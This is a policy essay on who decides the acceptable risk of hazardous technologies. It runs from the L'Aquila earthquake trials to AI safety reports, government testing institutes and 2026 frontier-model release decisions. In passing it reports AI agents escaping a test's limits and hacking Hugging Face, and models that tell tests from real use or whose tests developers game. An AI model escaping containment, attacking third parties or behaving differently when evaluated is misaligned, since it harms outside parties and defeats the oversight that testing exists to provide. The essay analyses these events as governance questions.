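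The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many residents used to leave their homes after a tremor and spend the night outdoors. Relatives later testified that some victims had felt shocks that evening and stayed inside because of the reassurance.

Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but the experts could have given residents a probability, which would have been more useful than "no danger". Suppose they had put the chance of a major earthquake on a given night at one in 1,000. By the cut-off formula for releasing an AI model, sleeping in the car would then be worthwhile for anyone who thought being caught indoors was more than 999 times as bad as a needless night in the car. A family in an old stone house might well think so even if a family in a modern concrete one did not. By telling residents there was "no danger", the official made that choice for both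 families.

### What the courts held

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. In October 2012 a judge in L'Aquila, Marco Billi, convicted all seven for the deaths of 29 people and sentenced each to six years in prison. He held that the seven had a duty to analyse the risk and to inform the public properly, and that their analysis had been superficial and generic. Many scientists abroad complained that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, but Billi said in his written reasons that this was not the charge.

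In November 2014 an appeal court ruled that the experts were responsible for analysing the risk and the Civil Protection Department for informing the public. It acquitted the six experts, finding that they had not been negligent by the scientific standards of the time and could not be convicted over an interview that De Bernardinis gave before he heard them. It upheld his conviction but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome in November 2015, and another court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

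L'Aquila meets the first condition of the three-part test, because advising residents whether to sleep outdoors required both an estimate of the chance of an earthquake and a judgment about how much disruption that chance justified. The second condition is half met. De Bernardinis said publicly that he was following the scientists, but nothing shows that the scientists were waiting for him or had publicly left the decision to his department at the time. They argued later, in court, that the decision was the department's. The third condition is not met, because officials had chosen to reassure people and a court could hold them accountable for that choice.

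The L'Aquila case is closer to the American ozone limit, where an official, Costle, presented his own choice as a scientific finding. De Bernardinis went further than Costle because he cited his scientists before they had finished their work.

### Does punishing people afterwards help?

The trials assigned responsibility slowly and narrowly. It took more than six years to establish that the experts were responsible for the analysis and the department for the message, which someone could have written down before the meeting. The one person whose conviction survived had spoken on television. The trials held nobody responsible for the larger failure to ask the experts what residents should do.

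The day after Billi's verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani, who chaired the Major Risks Commission, announced his resignation and said that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. The convictions may also have made officials quicker to issue warnings, since an adviser who could go to prison for reassuring people has an obvious reason to alarm them. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, the authorities told residents that another strong shock was possible. Thousands of people spent a night outdoors, but no strong shock came. The warning may have been sensible, and one episode is not enough to show that fear of prosecution caused it.

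Advisers fall silent or warn too much depending on what they expect courts to punish. Under Billi's ruling, a poor analysis was itself an offence, so saying nothing offered little protection. Under the final ruling, experts are fairly safe if they do competent work and leave public statements to officials. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives experts little legal reason to speak up when an official misreports them.

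In the model of the deadlock between the institute and the minister, fear of prosecution could double what a side loses by speaking, from 3 points to 6. That side would then speak only if it put the chance of an answer above 0.6, instead of 0.3. A penalty of 3 points for silence would bring that threshold back to 0.3.

After the earthquake, the Italian government convened an international commission of seismologists. The commission recommended in 2011 that the authorities keep the public informed about the changing probability of earthquakes and decide in advance what to do when it passes set levels. It noted that the chance of a large earthquake on a given day usually stays below 1% even after rising many times over. Someone therefore has to decide how to respond to a risk that is small but higher than usual, and this is easier to do openly before the tremors start.

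## Who do AI researchers and governments say should set the acceptable risk?

As with earthquake protection, someone has to decide in advance how much risk from AI is acceptable. Researchers and governments have described their roles in published documents, and in most of these they leave that decision to someone else.

### What the experts have put on record

Two international bodies assess the risks of advanced AI for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The one he chairs writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. In the first full edition, Bengio (2025) states that the 96 experts behind it aim to inform policy and do not recommend specific policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also recommend no specific policies in the second edition, even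 in the chapter on managing risk.

Governments can disown this report more easily than the IPCC's summaries because they only nominated advisers and did not approve its wording. The writers had full discretion over the text, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. This protects the writers from political pressure, but it also lets a minister welcome the report without accepting anything in it.

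The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and will report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

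The panel released that report on 1 July 2026. Bengio said in the press release from the United Nations (2026) that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and added that what happened next was "up to all of us". Guterres was urging governments to act rather than defer to the panel, but he did not say who should decide how much risk to accept.

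In the 2025 edition of the safety report, Bengio notes that AI developers often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, and that policymakers can offer guidance and set restrictions. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated risk of certain events below a set limit. He writes that one advantage of this approach is that "a publicly accountable body" defines what is acceptable.

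The same edition lists "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions researchers want progress on. Whether a threshold is sensible depends partly on values, so a government that waits for researchers to find one may wait a long time.

Outside these bodies, many researchers do say what they want governments and companies to do. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Later that year, prominent computer scientists and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John P. Nelson objects that such varied people could agree only on the tamest terms. The statement leaves out the harder part of the value question, which is what anyone should give up to reduce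 the risk.

### What governments have put on record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It does not prescribe risk tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets a level, it advises organisations to define a reasonable one themselves. That is understandable in a document meant for hospitals and banks as well as AI companies, but for the most capable models, it leaves the companies that create the risk to judge how much is acceptable.

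Some elected officials have opposed rules on the grounds that there is too little evidence for them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a different law, SB 53, which requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. His wait was therefore closer to ordinary delay than to circular deference, although SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk.

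National ministers have been vaguer. In a foreword to the 2025 safety report, the French and British ministers responsible for AI wrote that experts still disagreed about where the technology was heading, and looked forward to more discussion. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote of "significant evidence gaps" that governments had to address alongside innovation. None of the ministers said that rules must wait for the science, but they didn't say who should set limits in the meantime.

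Other officials have said that legislators do not know enough to decide. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) gives several examples. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" and proposed an agency with technically skilled staff. The sponsor of a New Jersey bill wanted people with deep AI experience to frame the state's policy because he thought a legislator should not "overprescribe" it.

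Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, thinks this deference produces bad policy. His main example is a task force on a national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its leaders to be technical experts, and only two paragraphs of its 104-page report describe the problem the resource was supposed to solve. He says the task force assumed that computing costs keep newcomers out of the industry, while market research suggests that in most cases they do not. He wants more economists and other non-technical experts in such posts. They would improve the answers to factual questions, but economists have no more authority than engineers to say how much risk the public should bear.

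Nelson would have the political process set the acceptable risk. He argues that experts cannot know in advance what goals citizens will have, and that governments should not "abdicate responsibility" for AI. He suggests starting from values that nearly everyone shares. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported physical safety and over 80% supported economic opportunity. But people who support both can still disagree about a model that increases opportunity and reduces safety, and Nelson recommends public deliberation to work through such conflicts.

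If Congress openly let Lieu's agency set the acceptable risk, there would be no circular deference, because the agency would have to answer for its choice. The danger is that legislators look to experts for a decision that the experts' mandates forbid them to make.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials face what Bengio and his co-writers call the "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared when harm comes, or it may be too late to prevent it.

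The first edition of the safety report ran into this problem before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. By the time the report appeared in January, OpenAI had shared results showing that its new model, o3, did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note warning that the report's risk assessments predated these advances.

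Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence arrives slowly. Major legislation takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. Companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability.

An extension of the cut-off formula shows what the dilemma turns on. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that conclusive evidence will arrive in a year. Holding the model back until then costs 1 if it is safe. Releasing it costs H if it is dangerous and does its harm before the evidence arrives. If q is the probability that a dangerous model does its harm first, holding back is better when

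0.05 × q × H > 0.95.

With H = 99, that is true whenever q is above about 19%, but with H = 9 it is never true, even if the harm is certain to come first. The answer would depend on H even if the estimates of the 5% and of q were perfect. So an official who lets a model stay on sale while she waits for evidence has acted on a view of H, whether or not she has stated one.

Governments and companies are trying to ease the dilemma with rules written in advance. Some require specific precautions once evidence of a risk appears, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. When the evidence is uncertain, the first kind of rule favours release and the second favours delay, so whoever chooses between them also chooses the default.

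### Do demands for proof delay action?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident.

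Another reason is that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure, so a government that acts only on measured harms will neglect them.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence as a delaying tactic. They set a passage from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues beside 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three passages sound alike, but that does not show that Lofgren was insincere or that the evidence on AI in 2024 was as strong as the evidence on smoking, which tobacco companies had reason to know was dangerous. Casper and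 colleagues make a more specific point about conflicts of interest, which is that five of the 17 writers of a well-known appeal for evidence-based AI policy had ties to companies that the article did not disclose.

That appeal asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. The case for waiting is that a rule based on a poor understanding of the technology may not work as intended. For example, some governments impose duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computation when answering a question, which does not count towards that amount. A model can therefore become more dangerous without triggering the rule.

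Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They think scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because duties to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. If the computing threshold for such a rule is badly set, the main harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

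They list 15 measures of this kind. By their count, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom only one, a government institute to study AI. So governments that said they needed more evidence had not used many of the ways to get it. Some have acted since then, as California did with SB 53.

The distinction addresses much of the worry about misfiring rules, though paperwork burdens a small developer more than a large one. But all 15 measures are "risk-agnostic", meaning that none sets a level of acceptable risk. A government that adopted them all would still have to decide what to do with the results.

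### What 272 experts said about responsibility

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

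The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and for most questions each rated only those they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). They also scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% if everyone made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk.

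These probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad.

On most risks, the experts gave both the developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) median responsibility scores of 4 or 5. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3, though the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. But one participant wrote that governance actors had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies", while another thought the emphasis should be on the "upstream" actors, as with social media platforms.

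These scores could reflect two very different situations. In aviation, manufacturers and regulators would probably both score near the top, because the manufacturer has to build a safe aircraft and the regulator has to set and enforce the standard. Manufacturers and regulators would also both score near the top in an industry where each expected the other to act. Saeri and colleagues recognise that sharing responsibility among several parties can provide layers of protection or create an "accountability sink", in which none of them takes responsibility.

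The survey cannot show which of these describes AI, because its measure of responsibility combined who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A developer might score 5 for causing a risk, and a regulator might score 5 for having a duty to reduce it. Neither score measures who should decide how much of the risk is acceptable. The experts agree that the work of reducing risk is shared, but nobody has been assigned that decision. Other dangerous industries assign it through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which Saeri and colleagues describe as nascent or absent for AI.

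They partly answer the value question themselves. They write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk governance frameworks, and they call for regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. They borrow the standard from other fields instead of defending one for AI, but it gives a minister something definite to accept or reject.

### Developers write the criteria

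Developers set the acceptable risk themselves as long as nobody else does. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. Most contain "if-then commitments", in which the company chooses both a risk threshold and how it will respond if a model reaches it. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

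The companies' choices differ widely. Bengio and colleagues summarise the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025, and several of these frameworks use the word "high" for a level of risk or capability.

| Developer | What follows a "high" rating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It requires safeguards and security controls |
| Microsoft | It requires further review and precautions |
| Meta | It does not release the model |
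| Naver, a South Korean company | It does not deploy the system |

Each company defines "high" in its own way, so Meta is not necessarily the more cautious one. An outsider cannot easily tell whose standard is stricter because the frameworks rarely state the acceptable probability of a given harm, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators do.

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many releases, though, the total risk can grow without anyone having accepted it. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises to about 2.6 times its starting level.

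Developers also have different incentives from the public. With H = 99, society's cut-off is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. A company that bears the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the harm would set its cut-off at about 9%. Concern for its reputation may make it more careful. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But a competitor that skips such precautions may gain customers.

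The European Union has gone further than most governments in making developers explain their decisions about risk. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories define their own criteria for accepting the most serious risks, but they have to justify these criteria in a framework that they give to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

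This record does not amount to circular deference across AI policy as a whole. Decisions about advanced models need answers to both the factual and the value questions, so the first condition of the three-part test is met. The second is only partly met, because the two international bodies have said they leave policy to governments, but governments have not collectively said they are waiting for those bodies, and both the EU and California have passed laws. In most places the arrangement is closer to a decision by someone who is not accountable, because a company chooses the acceptable risk and few laws make it defend the choice. There would be circular deference in any government whose experts and ministers had each left the same decision to the other.

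## What may government AI safety institutes decide?

The British government founded the first state institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, but did not give anyone the job of acting on the test results. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any AI system as "safe", and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

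Refusing to call a model safe is good scientific practice. Ministers acknowledged that tests might miss some of a model's capabilities or fail to show that its safeguards worked, so calling it safe would have overstated what the tests could establish. It would also have hidden a judgement about how much of the remaining risk was acceptable, as the words "no concern" do in the invented case. But somebody has to decide whether to release a model.

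Ministers were vague about who would decide. They expected the tests to support better-informed decisions by "governments and companies", and they made developers responsible for devising and running their own safety tests. No British law required a company to ask permission before releasing a model, so in practice the companies decided.

Ministers also made new rules depend on what the institute learned. They wrote that governments had to understand the technology better before they could regulate it effectively, starting with its risks. In a speech a week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A government that asks this fair question also needs to say how much understanding would be enough.

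### The law that Britain did not pass

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Parliament had passed no such law by November 2026. That month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first was that the government had not defined which harms and how much risk were acceptable. The committee wrote that the government must make this decision and be accountable to Parliament for it.

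Pressure for a law had grown since the summer. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough.

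In an October speech on AI risks, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI institute, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count, but no law to enforce.

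A week later the government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a British law would do little to restrain them. He said it might also cut Britain off from the technology it needed to defend itself. A day earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers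 to give independent researchers access to models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The government plans to seek international safeguards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Reynolds proposed that Britain accept less assurance about models in return for keeping access to them, and did not say that he was waiting for better science. To argue with his proposal, people would need to know how much extra risk he thinks the access justifies.

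### The American institute and its three names

The US Department of Commerce also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose voluntary guidance leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

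No statute sets out the centre's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as testing American models under voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings. Companies do not have to submit their models either, and Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was still urging Meta to do so in June 2026.

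The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, and Transformer puts its 2026 budget at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. By Transformer's count, the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News leaves out the loan and puts the British budget at about eight times the American one.

The administration tightened its control of the centre during 2026.

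| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days | Transformer |
| May | The Commerce Department deleted web pages about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft | Transformer |
| June | The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models | Transformer |
| By early November | Burns's replacement had resigned, and officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office | ABC News |

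Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. If so, he lost the post for reasons unrelated to his competence, much as scientists on the alleged "hit list" of the Reagan years risked losing advisory board seats.

The ban on publishing may have had a better justification, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. The ban came to light a week after an executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted the security concern in a letter to the White House but asked officials to let the centre publish as much as possible, because its findings help outside researchers and companies. The centre was still not publishing in November.

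Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff now answer to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Outsiders will struggle to detect interference while the findings stay secret. Members of Congress cannot ask why the government rejected findings they have never seen, whereas the leader of the opposition could ask Boris Johnson why he had rejected SAGE's advice once its minutes came out in October 2020.

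### What happened to three findings

In 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the testers found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped people make biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before the model came out. This improved safety without the need for a law. But OpenAI itself judged the repaired model fit to release, and British law did not require a minister or regulator to agree.

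The American centre's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, mattered mainly to a different audience, the models' potential users. The centre published the evaluations in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd writes that it found significant security vulnerabilities, and that publication helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Because the models are open, people can download and run their own copies, and a later repair does not reach the copies already in use. Each potential user therefore had to decide whether to accept the risk. Budd mentions no ruling by an official. A month after the second evaluation, the administration stopped the centre from publishing any more.

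*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) contains the British institute's most general finding. In it, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. That same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control and that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027.

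The finding reached the public within a day, and the head of the government responded personally. But he moved the decision to a negotiation with other governments, and less than a week later Reynolds rejected the domestic testing law. In the meantime, a company releasing a model in Britain faced the same rules as before the letter.

### Does testing without powers achieve anything?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), from a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, argued that evaluations cannot establish that a model is safe. It drew on interviews with dozens of people who work on evaluations or on safety in other industries, and gave three main reasons:

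- Developers can game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to run.
- Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the version that reaches customers.
- Safety depends on how people use a model and where. Testers know roughly how patients will take a new drug, but a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of different products.

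The GPT-5 case shows that we can infer little about a model's remaining flaws from the number repaired. Suppose that a developer finds 20 flaws in a model and an institute, searching independently, finds 12, of which 4 are also on the developer's list. The institute therefore found one in five of the flaws the developer found. If it found the same share of all flaws, the model has 60 in total. Together the teams found 28 different flaws (20 + 12 − 4), so about 32 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their searches look more thorough than they were. Even if the developer repairs all 28 known flaws, whether to release a model with 32 undiscovered ones is a value question.

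The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that the British institute had no power to block a release or attach conditions to it. It compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and regulators cannot refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers".

These two criticisms are in tension, because if evaluations reveal little about safety, a regulator that blocked a model because of one would be acting on weak evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed improving the evidence as well, by testing products in the settings where people use them and requiring companies to hand over training data. A regulator can also act on imperfect evidence if someone has told it how much risk is acceptable. Drug regulators do this routinely, since no clinical trial is large enough to reveal every rare side effect.

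The repairs to GPT-5 the following year showed that "only meaningful" was too strong. The case for keeping the institute out of regulation is that a developer has much more reason to show its product's weaknesses to a tester who will help fix them than to an official who may ban the product. Researchers may also prefer studying models to enforcing rules. The committee of MPs that wanted new powers still credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and warned that both needed protecting.

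The British institute's growth fits this argument. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024), and Narayan counted more than four times as many technical experts there in October 2026. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide early access to their latest models. The British institute has since tested more than 30 models, and CEPA reports that even the Ada Lovelace Institute now calls the British institute's work "world-leading".

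However, the American centre stayed out of regulation too, and it has fewer staff and less influence. In a comparison by Transformer, the developers' documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Neither body has regulatory powers, so the lack of them cannot explain the difference. Money, staff and political support are more likely explanations. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, while the White House dismissed the American centre's chosen head within a week.

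The lists are imperfect evidence of influence, because developers choose what to include and the American centre may have reported flaws in confidence. A listed flaw also shows only that a developer took a finding seriously enough to mention it. But the companies had no obligation to credit a foreign government's testers, and they did so in several documents, which suggests that the testers found things the companies had missed.

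Leung's two posts give the institute a route to the prime minister that most advisory bodies lack. Her position also resembles that of Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, who advised ministers on policy he was helping to run. If Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser, recommends against a testing law, people may wonder whether she is speaking as a scientist who knows the limits of the tests or as a member of his team.

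### When access depends on another government

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

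The British government could not insist on access, because companies had been giving it to the institute voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, and developers could again share models with Britain before release. The US government had thus both ended and restored the institute's access.

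This episode confirms the MPs' complaint that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, but it also supports Reynolds's side of the argument about powers. If British law had required early access while the White House was asking companies to refuse it, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5.1 out of Britain altogether. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a country with nearly 70 million potential customers could make access a condition of doing business there. That may sway a company, but probably not one under pressure from its own government.

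A law would be more useful for governing what happens after a test. The MPs pointed out that nothing guarantees any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the GPT-5 case, OpenAI accepted the findings. If it had disputed them, the institute could have published its objections or complained to a minister, but the minister would have had no specific power to stop the release.

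### Do the institutes fit the three-part test?

Britain met all three conditions in the institute's first months. Anyone making a rule about releasing frontier models has to answer both the factual question and the value question. Ministers had said they were waiting to understand the technology better, and the institute's remit left release decisions to "governments and companies". The result was a decision by default, for which no minister had to give reasons. Ministers had not tied the delay to a particular finding or date, so it was not an ordinary delay.

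Unusually, though, this circle began with ministers rather than with scientists refusing to decide. Ministers founded an institute with no power over releases, then said that regulation should wait for its findings. By Thompson's criteria, most of the responsibility therefore lies with the ministers, who could have changed the institute's remit or set an acceptable level of risk themselves. The institute's leaders could still have publicly asked them to do so.

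The AI Security Institute (its name since February 2025) did begin work on part of the value question. In an account of its first year, it described an international agreement to identify capabilities that models should not have without suitable safeguards, such as helping to make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. It wrote that it was working with industry, academics and other countries to "flesh out specific thresholds". In November 2026, MPs were still listing risk thresholds among the missing parts of British policy. If governments had adopted the institute's thresholds without debate, they would have been deferring one-sidedly to the experts and companies who drafted them.

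By then the circular deference had ended for a different reason. Reynolds defended the absence of a testing law by pointing to other countries and to Britain's need for their technology, rather than to scientific uncertainty. Burnham was likewise waiting for a G20 agreement. Both have to answer to Parliament for that policy, so the policy no longer meets the second condition, and no longer clearly meets the third. Companies still decide on individual releases, and they are not accountable to anyone in Britain for those decisions.

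The American case fails the second condition throughout 2026. The White House was willing to decide without waiting for the centre, and showed little sign of following it. The centre had reportedly tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No law obliged the White House to consult the centre, so it did not have to explain how much weight it had given the tests.

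## Who decided on the release of the most capable models in 2026?

Until June 2026, developers in the United States, as in Britain, decided for themselves whether to release a model. The White House then intervened twice in a month. By autumn, a company or an official had made a clear decision about each of several leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The record contains much less about who judged the remaining risk acceptable, and by what standard.

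### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes federal agencies and companies scrambling to get access. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the then head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

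Anthropic itself judged a general release of Mythos too risky, though outsiders checked some of the facts. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a preview version on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

One company's restraint could have only a limited effect. The same institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, although on a network without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In February, Anthropic had already withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason was that if one developer paused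 while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might end up less safe.

### An order that rules out licensing

Mythos prompted a debate in the White House. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, and technology companies and other officials objected. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute. A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

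The section on new models, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main provisions:

- Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.
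- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

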